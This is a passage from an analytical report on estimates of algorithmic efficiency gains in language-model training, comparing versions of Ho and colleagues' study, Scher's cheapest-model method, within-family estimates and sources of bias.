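The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 result as more suspect than the other two, but reports finding no strong reason to exclude it. The overall range is therefore 1 to 50 times a year, even though the families' values of k differ by less than a factor of two.

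In Ho and colleagues' fit, both parts of the ratio are uncertain. The 90% interval is 0.020 to 0.050 for the data size coefficient and 0.017 to 0.082 for the coefficient for yearly progress in data efficiency. The central values give a 6.6-month doubling time for effective data, while combining opposite extremes gives 2 months or about 24. This range exaggerates the uncertainty, since both extremes would rarely occur together, but the published interval for the overall halving time is also asymmetric, extending 2.8 months below the median and 5.2 months above it.

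### The test on non-transformer models

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to the non-transformers alone, about half of the data, because the arrival of the transformer might account for much of the measured progress. In the first version of the study, they estimated a halving time of 8.8 months for these models, close to their estimate of 8.4 months for the whole dataset, but with a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months. In the final version, the 90% interval was −11.7 to 8.0 months.

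A negative halving time means that the compute needed for a fixed performance grew over time. Nobody thinks language-model training became less efficient for a decade. The negative values arose because a substantial number of the repeated fits to resampled data showed efficiency getting worse. The data on non-transformers therefore cannot rule out zero progress, and the central figure of 8.8 months provides little support for the main estimate, even though the two are close.

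The limits of such an interval are easy to misread because halving times are not ordered from slow to fast progress. Very slow progress has a huge positive halving time, no progress has an infinite one, and a slow decline has a huge negative one. Taken literally, the range from −30.6 to 34.8 months excludes little or no change but includes impossibly fast progress, with a halving time near zero. Yearly rates would be clearer because they run in order from decline through zero to rapid progress.

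Losing half the models should by itself raise the standard error by only about 40%. The interval grew by much more, probably because the remaining models also cover a narrower range of sizes and dates, which makes the effects of compute and time harder to tell apart. The interval also widened on the full dataset when Ho and colleagues counted every pass through the training text as new data and assumed a single pass where a paper did not give the number. The median halving time was 1.7 months, with a 95% interval of −7.3 to 20.2 months. They suspect the single-pass assumption was a poor one, because the interval stayed positive, at 0.9 to 22.0 months, when they left out the models it applied to.

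### Uncertainty about the formula itself

Resampling keeps the formula fixed, so the interval for a single formula doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Ho and colleagues included part of that uncertainty by pooling the halving times from different formulas. The variance of the pooled halving times is the average variance within each formula plus the variance between the formulas' means, so it exceeds the average within-formula variance whenever those means differ.

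The pooled estimate of 7.5 months has a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between about 1.5-fold and 64-fold, compared with 2-fold to 12-fold for the main formula alone. The pool weights all formulas equally, however well they predicted the data, which makes the interval wider than weighting by accuracy would. But it includes only formulas that Ho and colleagues thought of, and nearly all of them assume steady exponential progress, so the pooling cannot account for progress that came in bursts or depended strongly on the size of the training run.

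Differences between studies are larger still. Epoch AI collected estimates for pre-training, and their error bars together ran from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The newsletter essay that reports this range gives a personal best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. That guess includes post-training and depends partly on judgement, because there is too little public data on post-training to calculate a trend.

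### What this means for a one-year estimate

Ho and colleagues write that their method depends heavily on having many data samples across many years and is "unable to give reliable fine-grained information", for example about progress over shorter time scales. If an analyst with 20 models and an s of 1 measured a threefold gain over a single year, the formula for the standard error would give a 95% interval from 0.7 to 14, so the analyst could not tell rapid progress from none.

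Adding more models per year would narrow the interval only slowly. The error depends on r × T³, where r is the number of models per year and T is the number of years, so one year of data would need 27 times as many models per year to match the precision of three. At 20 models a year, that is 540 models released in a single year, all with known compute and comparable test scores. Ho and colleagues collected just over 400 from eleven years, and could use little more than half of them.

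Reducing the scatter is more promising. If s fell from 1 to 0.2, a single year with 20 models would give as precise an estimate as three years do now. A researcher could achieve something like this by retraining old and new designs on the same data, with the same code and the same test, as Hernandez and Brown did for images. Ho and colleagues also consider experiments better suited to measuring the gains from particular innovations. But an experiment covers only the techniques the researcher knows about and can reproduce, and leading AI companies do not publish all of theirs. An analyst using only public models has to fit several years together to get a usable interval, and the resulting rate is an average over those years.

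## How one estimate changed between its versions

Ho and colleagues released their study in March 2024 and published a revised version late that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but nearly every number behind that figure changed. The March abstract gives a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The NeurIPS abstract gives a wider interval, 2 to 22 months, even though it is a 90% interval, which would be narrower than a 95% interval from the same data.

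### The two versions side by side

| Quantity | March 2024 (95% intervals) | NeurIPS version (90% intervals) |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time in the abstract | 8 months (5 to 14) | 8 months (2 to 22) |
| Main formula | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (3.3 to 11.3) |
| Pooled formulas | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (1.7 to 22.5) |
| Main formula, all models kept, correlated errors allowed for | 8.1 months (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 months (1.5 to 9.9) |
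| Main formula with a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 months (4.0 to 17.1) | 5.5 months (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Main formula with irreducible loss | 8.8 months (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 months (2.4 to 10.8) |
| Compute saving from the transformer | 7.2× (3.3× to 45.7×) | 9.6× (4.3× to 34.5×) |
| Compute saving from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law | 1.75× to 4× | 1.25× to 1.6× |
| Total gain, 2014 to 2023 | 22,000× | 22,000× |

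The final version of Ho and colleagues' paper labels the pooled interval inconsistently. The abstract gives 2 to 22 months at 90%, the results section gives 1.7 to 22.5 months at 95%, and an appendix gives 1.7 to 22.5 months at 90%. A footnote lists a new pooled interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months alongside the old 95% intervals from March. This new interval is almost certainly the 95% one, which makes 1.7 to 22.5 months the 90% interval.

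The footnote also has a new 95% interval for the main formula, 2.4 to 14.8 months, while a table elsewhere in the appendix has 2.6 to 14.8. Ho and colleagues repeated the fit only 100 times to get such intervals, so the lower limit depends on the two or three shortest halving times and may shift a little from run to run.

### Why the interval widened and the headline did not move

The interval in the abstract widened more than either of the two intervals behind it, because the abstract switched from one to the other. The 5 to 14 months given in March 2024 was the main formula's interval, rounded, and the later 2 to 22 months was the pooled interval. At the 95% level, the main formula's interval went from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8, and the pooled interval went from 1.5–17.6 to 0.9–24.6. If Ho and colleagues had used the pooled interval in their first abstract, it would have been about 1.5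 to 18 months. When the 95% intervals are compared on a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for roughly two-thirds of the widening, and changes to the data and to the pooling account for the rest.

The pooled interval is better to quote because it includes some of the uncertainty about the formula. In yearly terms, the abstract's range widened from 1.8–5.3 times to 1.5–64 times, almost entirely at the upper end.

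The central figure stayed at eight months partly because of rounding. In March, the main formula's 8.4 months and the pooled 7.8 months both rounded to eight. In the final version, only the pooled estimate, 7.5 months, does. Between the two versions, the yearly efficiency gain implied by the main formula's median rose from 2.7-fold to 3.9-fold. Over five years, that raises the total gain from about 140-fold to about 900-fold.

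The 22,000-fold gain also stayed the same, although the pooled halving time changed. The March version's halving time of 7.8 months compounds to only about 15,000-fold over nine years, so the 22,000-fold figure fits the final version better than the March version, where it first appeared.

### What moved the main estimate

Ho and colleagues say in an appendix that they reviewed their data a second time and fixed the errors they found. They say the effect on the results is well within the uncertainty they had already reported, and 6.1 months lies inside the March interval. Both versions cover the same years with about the same number of models, so the review may have improved the estimate for those years but did not make it more current.

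Most of the change came from β_data, the exponent for the amount of training data, which fell from 0.040 to 0.030, or about one standard error. β_year, the yearly gain in the formula's data term, rose only from 0.036 to 0.038. The doubling time of effective data depends on the ratio of the two, so it fell from about 9.2 months to 6.6. In the corrected data, extra training text reduced loss by less, while loss at a given model size fell only slightly faster over time. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to 1.8 doublings of data instead of 1.3.

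The robustness checks changed along with the main estimate. In March, the three variants of the main formula in the table gave 8.0 to 8.8 months, which looked like strong support for the estimate of 8.4. In the final version they gave 4.5 to 5.5 months, which does not overlap with the March range. All the variants use largely the same data, so an error in the data affects all of them. Agreement between such checks shows that the result does not depend much on certain modelling choices, but not that the data are right.

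The estimate changed far more in one check, where Ho and colleagues counted every pass through the training text as new data and assumed a single pass when a paper gave no number. The halving time fell from 9.1 months to 1.7 months.

Between versions, the main formula's estimate became faster, but its simplest cross-check became slower overall. This check directly compares the compute of models that reach the same perplexity. In March, it gave 14.9 months for models matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, a large model from DeepMind. The final version gives 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 for ALiBi, and drops GPT-2 and Gopher. Both of the final comparisons fall outside the main formula's 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months but inside the pooled one, which is another reason to prefer the pooled interval.

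The measured gains from individual innovations changed too. The transformer's compute saving rose from 7.2-fold in the March version to 9.6-fold in the final one, but at the main formula's rates it is now equivalent to about 20 months of progress, down from about 24. The discussion at the end of the final paper still gives the March interval for the transformer's gain, 3 to 46 times.

The estimated saving from dividing compute better between model size and data fell from 1.75–4 times to 1.25–1.6 times. The calculation compares two published scaling laws and uses none of the 231 models, so the data review cannot explain the drop. Ho and colleagues must have changed the calculation or its inputs.

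### The code bug and the older figures

In 2026, a note to the table of estimates in Epoch AI's newsletter reported that the researcher Parker Whitfill had noticed a bug in the code. According to the note, fixing it "didn't change the numbers very much", but the note does not describe the bug or give the size of the change. It also attributes the wider interval to updated data and says the central estimate stayed the same. Updated data is only part of the explanation, because the pooling method and the choice of interval also changed. The central estimate stayed the same only for the pooled figure.

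The newsletter's table gives the study's rate as 3 times a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64. These limits are the 22 and 2 months in the NeurIPS abstract converted into yearly factors, so they belong to the 90% interval. The 95% interval, 0.9 to 24.6 months, converts to a range of 1.4 to about 10,000 times a year. The upper limit is too high to be believable because the pooled fits constrain fast rates poorly.

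The March figures remained in use after the revision. A May 2026 copy of Ho and colleagues' summary on Epoch AI's website still gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. It also put the gain from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law at 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress. At an eight-month halving time, the revised saving of 1.25 to 1.6 times would equal only about three to five months. Bengio and colleagues' range of two- to sixfold a year probably comes from the superseded version, because it is very close to the March interval for the main formula, which converts to 1.8 to 6.3 times a year.

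### Four kinds of revision

Published estimates change for four reasons. A correction fixes a mistake in the data or code. New data adds language models, usually more recent ones. A new statistical model produces a different estimate from the same data. A new definition changes what the number refers to.

| Change in Ho and colleagues' study | Kind of revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Second review of the data | Correction | Probably most of the fall from 8.4 to 6.1 months |
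| Bug in the code | Correction | Small |
| Different pooling of the formulas | New statistical model | Part of the wider pooled interval |
| Abstract uses the pooled interval, at 90% | New definition | Most of the change from 5–14 to 2–22 months |
| Different reference models in the direct comparisons | New definition | From 6–15 to 11–17 months |

In March, Ho and colleagues pooled the ten specifications that predicted best, so the same formula could appear several times with different strengths of regularisation, while formulas that predicted less well dropped out. In the final version, each formula enters once, with its best regularisation strength, to better represent the disagreement between formulas. Ho and colleagues made this change together with the data review, so the published figures do not show how much each contributed to the wider pooled interval.

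None of the changes added later models, so the data window did not move forward and the NeurIPS version is no more current than the March one, despite its later date.

### Capability scores change as well

Later studies often replace perplexity with broader measures of capability, and the organisations that publish those measures revise them. As possible replacements, the newsletter mentions the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2026, METR made a correction that cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

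If a correction lowered every model's time horizon by 20%, the growth rate would not change. A correction that lowered only recent models' time horizons would slow the measured growth, and the effect would be larger over a shorter period. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months. Over two years it doubles six times, and lowering the latest value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which lengthens the estimated doubling time to 4.2 months. Over one year, the same cut lengthens it to 4.5 months.

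The part of the trend credited to algorithms changes by a larger percentage than the whole trend, because it is what remains after subtracting the effect of compute. If compute accounts for half of the one-year rise, the cut lowers the whole trend by 11% but the algorithmic part by 21%.

The ECI changes more often. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from results that Epoch AI updates periodically. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a model's score can change because a single fit covers all the data. If new models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, for example, its estimated difficulty can rise, and older models tested on it can gain points without being retested. Epoch AI keeps the scale roughly fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to a staff comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities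 Index (ECI)*.

These revisions can be small. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 0.4-point revision equals about ten days of progress. The 90% interval for o1's score, 140.9 to 143.7, is seven times the size of the revision.

Corrections to the benchmarks also affect the index. Epoch AI found errors in about 40% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. As Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains, the index now rescales those scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%, which turns a raw score of 30% into 50%. Epoch AI also moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026, according to the list of reports in its *Publications*, partly to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

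Such revisions also affect efficiency estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses the approach behind the ECI, bases its estimate on the ratio of the yearly rise in b (the capability that compute does not explain) to k (the gain from extra compute). Multiplying every score by the same number scales b and k equally, so the estimated factor does not change. A revision that affects mainly recent models changes the rise in b. With the paper's central values, a 10% lower rise cuts the factor from 5.9 to 4.9, and a 10% higher rise lifts it to 7.0.

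Re-estimating old models can matter just as much, because k comes from only a dozen LLaMA models. Revising their scores would change the estimated efficiency gain for the newest models, even if the newest models' own scores stayed the same.

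## Faster estimates from recent models only

None of the revisions to Ho and colleagues' study added a model released after 2023, so researchers had to build new datasets to estimate the rate for later years. Most of their estimates exceed the roughly threefold yearly gain that an eight-month halving time implies. They have mainly used two methods. One tracks the least compute developers need to reach a fixed level of capability over time. The other compares models in the same family that differ only in size to measure how much extra compute improves capability, then attributes the rest of the improvement to better algorithms and data.

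### The cheapest-model method

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the cheapest-model method to models from 2023 to 2025. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and corrected a few figures he thought were wrong. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

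He set capability levels at every five points on the index, from 5 to 65. For each level, he went through the models that had reached it, in order of release, and kept each one that used less training compute than all the earlier ones. He then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level.

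| Level | Models that reached it | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
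| 40 | 22 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The median rate is 16 times a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also calculated a weighted mean by averaging the logarithms of the rates. He chose the weights himself, between 5 and 9 for the levels up to 45 and zero for the higher levels, whose lines are each fitted to two models. The result is 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60, or a halving time of about two months. A plain average of the yearly factors would be about 2,500, almost entirely because of level 45.

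As a check, Scher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B took about 7.8 × 10^23 and did better on the index's tests when it reasoned at length before answering. This 11-fold reduction in training compute amounts to about 47-fold a year. However, the newer model needed about 60 million output tokens to complete the tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. At the prices Scher thought fairest, running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one, so the higher cost of use offset part of the saving in training.

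### How a few models can distort the rate

The first model to reach level 45 in Scher's data was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025 after a very large training run. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less compute. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The fitted line falls about 300-fold between February and September 2025, which is equivalent to 30,000-fold per year. Without Grok 3, the rate is still above 3,000-fold per year.

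Level 45 has 12% of the total weight in Scher's average but contributes 30% of the result. Removing it would lower the weighted mean from 57 times a year to about 25, and removing level 25 as well would lower it to about 17, close to the median. The median is therefore the safer of his two figures.

The line for level 10 has only three models. When Scher recalculated each line with one model left out at a time, the rate at this level ranged from 1.15 to ten million times a year.

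*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a more extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month for a year would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million. When Scher added models with less certain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the levels from 50 upwards implied yearly rates between 145 million and 2.65 × 10^16, and he gave those levels no weight.

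Errors in the compute estimates also tend to overstate progress, because the method always picks the model with the lowest estimated compute. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200 times a year, until he found that two models with mistaken compute figures were determining the trend. Smaller errors have the same effect but are harder to notice. Suppose every model at a given level used the same compute, and the estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.7 in either direction. The lowest of 50 such estimates would on average be about a third of the lowest of five. As the number of models grew from five to 50, the method would therefore show a threefold saving even though the compute used had not changed.

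The first model to reach a level affects the slope just as much. GPT-4 scored 21.5 on the index and is the first in Scher's data to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models that presumably used less compute, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, had already passed the lowest level, but their compute figures are unknown. Four of the lines therefore start from a model more capable than the level required, which makes them steeper.

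Estimates from an earlier use of the method also depend on which models are compared. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* reports that the compute needed for a given score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell tenfold a year for three years. It also compares two models with similar scores. DeepMind's Chinchilla used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP in March 2022 and Qwen-14B used 2.5 × 10^23 in September 2023, a reduction of only about 1.7-fold a year.

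### Objections and replies

Scher published the study to invite criticism. One commenter argued that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. The commenter reasoned that their developers had probably used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient algorithms, so any developer that caught up with them would look efficient. Without the two models, Scher got a weighted mean of 44 and the same median of 16. The commenter withdrew the claim but still thought the mean had changed a lot, given that in effect only one model had been removed.

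Scher conceded that the compute data were weak. Companies often don't disclose training compute, and he left out models for which Epoch AI had no good estimate. If OpenAI's o1 had been included, it would have been the first to reach Grok 3's level. It may also have used less compute, which would have made the level-45 line less steep. One commenter expected missing models to generally make the lines steeper, because some of them are probably among the most efficient. Another noted that Artificial Analysis had only estimated some older models' scores and hadn't explained how. Scher replied that models released since July 2024, nearly all of which Artificial Analysis had tested, gave similar rates.

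Two of the objections concern what the scores measure. Developers increasingly tune models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time, so later models look more capable than they are. Scher accepted both as important limitations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* roughly tests the first by comparing models' estimated capability on benchmarks whose results leading companies report with their capability on benchmarks those companies ignore. The difference was equivalent to two or three months of progress, and chance could have produced it. The test does not measure whether tuning has increased over the years, which is what would bias an estimated rate of progress.

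Later models are also more likely to have had reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Scher asked why this should not count as algorithmic progress, as the transformer does. The commenter answered that training compute used to be a good measure of how expensive a capability was, but reasoning models shift much of the expense to the time of use. Scher thinks the cost of use is usually too small to matter for dangerous tasks, and cites a study in which a working software exploit cost about $24. The commenter agreed about such cheap tasks but thought cost does matter for the hardest work models can usefully do today.

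The most general criticism was that a reliable method would not give answers as far apart as 1.15 and 19,400 times a year. Those were the lowest and highest results across Scher's levels when he used only the compute estimates that Epoch AI was most confident in. Scher replied that he did not trust any single figure either, but that most were still above the threefold gain he had previously believed in. The commenter also thought three was too low for catch-up.

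Scher forecasts a 20-fold reduction in compute per year for 2026, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later the least compute needed to score 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. His critic predicted 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold reduction. The two forecasts are close, although the critic expected this way of measuring to overstate catch-up progress. Checking the predictions requires scores on the December 2025 version of the index, and Scher expected the index's contents to change.

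The forecast of 20 has been repeated less often than the headline figure of 60. *The Closing Window* gives a range for algorithmic progress that ends at 60 times a year and cites Scher as one of its sources, so the upper end is probably his weighted mean.

### The within-family method

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses k for the gain in capability from extra compute, measured within Meta's LLaMA families, and b for the part of capability that compute does not explain. It divides the yearly rise in b by k to find how much extra compute would have produced the same gain. In its main estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six, each year, which means it halves every 4.7 months. Estimates based on single families range from 4 to 20 times a year.

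The central figures agree with what is known about compute growth. The best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year. If algorithms and data supplied 0.297 of that, extra compute supplied about 0.25. At a k of 0.168, that corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the estimate of about fivefold from Bengio and colleagues.

The paper also tries several other ways of estimating the rate from its data.

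| Variant | k | Yearly efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, most capable models | 0.168 | 6× |
| Main estimate, most efficient models | 0.168 | 9× (3× to 40×) |
| k from all models at once, most capable models | 0.22 | 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×) |
| k from all models at once, most efficient models | 0.22 | 3.5× (2.6× to 4.8×) |
| One regression on compute and date | about 0.12 | 20× (7× to 40×) |
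| Direct comparison of equally capable models | not used | 10× (2× to 400×) |

Most of the spread in the estimates comes from k, the estimated effect of compute. Fitting one line through all the models overstates k and understates algorithmic progress, because later models have both more compute and better algorithms. The single regression is meant to separate the effects of compute and date, but the two rise together, and it gives a low k and fast progress.

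The direct comparison applies the cheapest-model method to ten overlapping bands of capability. Six of the ten rates are between 2 and 10 times a year, and two are 300 or more. The paper calls this method "quite unreliable" and uses it only to check the main estimate. Scher objects that the direct comparison draws on more models than the dozen used to estimate k. He is right about the sample size, but his method selects extreme models and an estimate of k does not, so his result is not necessarily better.

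Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon in place of a score built from benchmarks. They assume that the logarithm of a model's time horizon rises in proportion to the logarithm of its effective compute. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then:

growth of efficiency = (growth of time horizon / slope) − growth of compute

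All three growth rates are yearly and in natural logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that log time horizon rises by about 0.454 for each unit of log compute, which is the slope. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year, and dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62 for effective compute. Compute growing about 3.9-fold a year accounts for 1.35 of this. The remaining 1.27 is the paper's estimate of algorithmic progress, equal to a gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37. Epoch AI's table rounds this to 3 times a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

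This estimate includes gains from post-training and measures something closer to useful work than a benchmark score does. Its weak point is again the slope, which comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. For most of these models, Whitfill and colleagues inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores instead of measuring it. A slope of 0.40 would give about 5 times a year, and 0.50 would give about 2.8.

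The result also depends on the seven-month doubling time, which was measured over 2019 to 2025. If the time horizon now doubles every four months, as some estimates for the period since 2024 suggest, and nothing else has changed, the same calculation gives a factor of about 25 per year.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher's estimate describes catch-up progress, the fall in training compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the algorithmic gain that makes the most capable models better. Measuring it directly would require testing older algorithms with today's compute, which hardly anyone does.

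Catch-up can be faster because a developer who is catching up knows that the goal is reachable, may know how the leader reached it, and can often use the leader's model to produce training data. A company trying to do something no model has done before has none of these advantages.

A catch-up rate can be calculated only for levels that a model reached some time ago, because fitting a line requires later models that reach the same level with less training compute. When Scher collected his data in December 2025, level 65 had only one model on its line and therefore no rate. Levels 50 to 60 had two models each, released within eight weeks of each other. Every level that counted toward his average was first reached in his data between March 2023 and February 2025. Applying his rate of 16 or 60 to the best current models assumes that the compute needed to match them will fall as quickly as it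 did for GPT-4.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) measures both kinds of progress in one dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Its regression relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to the model's training compute, its developer and which of three periods it was released in. The period effect measures progress that all developers shared. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, shared progress raised scores as much as a 7.5-fold increase in training compute would have. The midpoints of those periods are about 20 months apart, so this is about 3.5-fold a year.

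A yearly rate does not show when the gain occurred. In the regression table, the effect for the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, is already about 7.8-fold, so all of the measured shared gain came before the last period. The standard errors are too large to tell a pause from steady progress. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain is only about 2.2-fold and not distinguishable from no gain.

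Progress below the frontier was much faster. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro after correcting for guessing. The compute it needed fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. Even over the longest period consistent with the data, January 2023 to March 2025, these falls amount to about 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Shared progress explains roughly half of the 50-fold fall, and techniques particular to one company explain the rest.

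They attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best model in their first period is Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last is GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Scaling alone more than accounts for the difference in score between the two models.

This probably overstates the role of compute. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was well ahead of Llama 2 70B, so the comparison starts below the frontier. At fivefold growth a year, compute would have risen only about 14-fold in 20 months. The figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate that the paper calls very uncertain, and the dataset leaves out reasoning models, which led the frontier from late 2024. By contrast, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes slightly more than half of frontier progress to algorithms and data in its central estimates.

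### Prices and other recent figures

The price of using a model is a partial check on the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. For open-weight models, where competition keeps profits small, it estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices. Scher treats price trends as a small reason to lower his estimate.

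*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this threefold figure with Epoch AI's eight-month halving time and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. The three numbers are close, but one describes pre-training up to 2023, another describes the price of use, and the third is a company leader's impression, so their agreement is weak evidence of the rate today.

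Newer papers do not necessarily use newer data. In October 2026, Tadepalli used a baseline of about threefold a year that pools four earlier estimates. One of them is the superseded halving time from the first version of Ho and colleagues' study.

### Anson Ho's revised judgement

Anson Ho, lead author on the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year in Epoch AI's newsletter. He now considers the threefold figure from the 2024 study too conservative. His 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold a year corresponds to a halving time of between about two months and a year.

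The guess is higher partly because it covers post-training. Ho lists estimates that single post-training techniques were worth 5 to 30 times more compute and that the first reasoning models gained about 10-fold on science and mathematics tests. He also cites an informal estimate from Anthropic, published without reasons, that post-training improves threefold a year. He does not calculate his guess from these figures, but a threefold gain in each of pre-training and post-training would multiply to a ninefold gain.

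The newer estimates are also higher. Scher's median is 16 times a year, and the main and alternative methods in the Rosetta Stone paper give 6, 10 and 20. Ho doubts all of these numbers, but he thinks such different methods are unlikely to all show gains of several times a year by coincidence.

He gives one comparison that does not depend on a large dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores much higher on MMLU. The scores of GPT models of different sizes indicate how much compute the older approach would have needed to match it. This implies algorithmic progress of 2 to 5 times a year, which is below his best guess but within his interval.

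Some of Ho's own arguments point to a lower figure. Tuning to benchmarks probably inflates the estimates a little. At ten times a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better data explains much of the gap, along with a few techniques that save more compute in larger training runs. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess could change from one day to the next.

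## Errors that more data do not remove

Estimates of algorithmic progress should become more precise as developers release more models, but they can still be wrong, because more data reduces only the error that comes from chance. Suppose the true rate is 0.45 a year in natural-log units (a factor of 1.6 a year), and a biased method gives 0.93 on average (a factor of 2.5). With a standard error of 0.3, the 95% interval around 0.93 is 0.34 to 1.52, which contains the true rate. With four times as many models, the standard error halves and the interval narrows to 0.64 to 1.22, which excludes the true rate.

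### Selection bias

Ho and colleagues' formula leaves out differences between developers, which can be large. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compared three model families on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, by Parker Whitfill, works out what happens if such differences are related to the resources that developers use. Whitfill keeps only the data term of the scaling law and takes logarithms:

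ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × (Y − Y0) − β × ε

The symbols come from Ho and colleagues' formula, with β short for β_data, and the rate of progress is β_year / β. The new term, ε, is how far a developer's skill in using data is above or below the average for that date. Analysts cannot observe ε, so they fit the equation without it.

Leaving ε out does no harm if it has nothing to do with D. But suppose that developers with better algorithms also train on more text. Their models then have a low loss for two reasons, and the fit puts both down to the amount of text. The estimate of β is too high, and since β is the denominator of the rate, the estimated rate is too low. If developers with better algorithms train on less text, the estimated rate is too high. Economists call this omitted-variable bias. A formula in the note's appendix, slightly rearranged, gives its size:

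estimated rate + g = (true rate + g) / (1 + s)

Here g is the yearly growth of training data in natural-log units. The selection strength s is the covariance between ε and ln D divided by the variance of ln D around its time trend. The number of models does not appear in the formula. If training data grows 2.7-fold a year (g = 1) and the true rate is 0.45, the estimate is 0.16 when s = 0.25 and 0.93 when s = −0.25.

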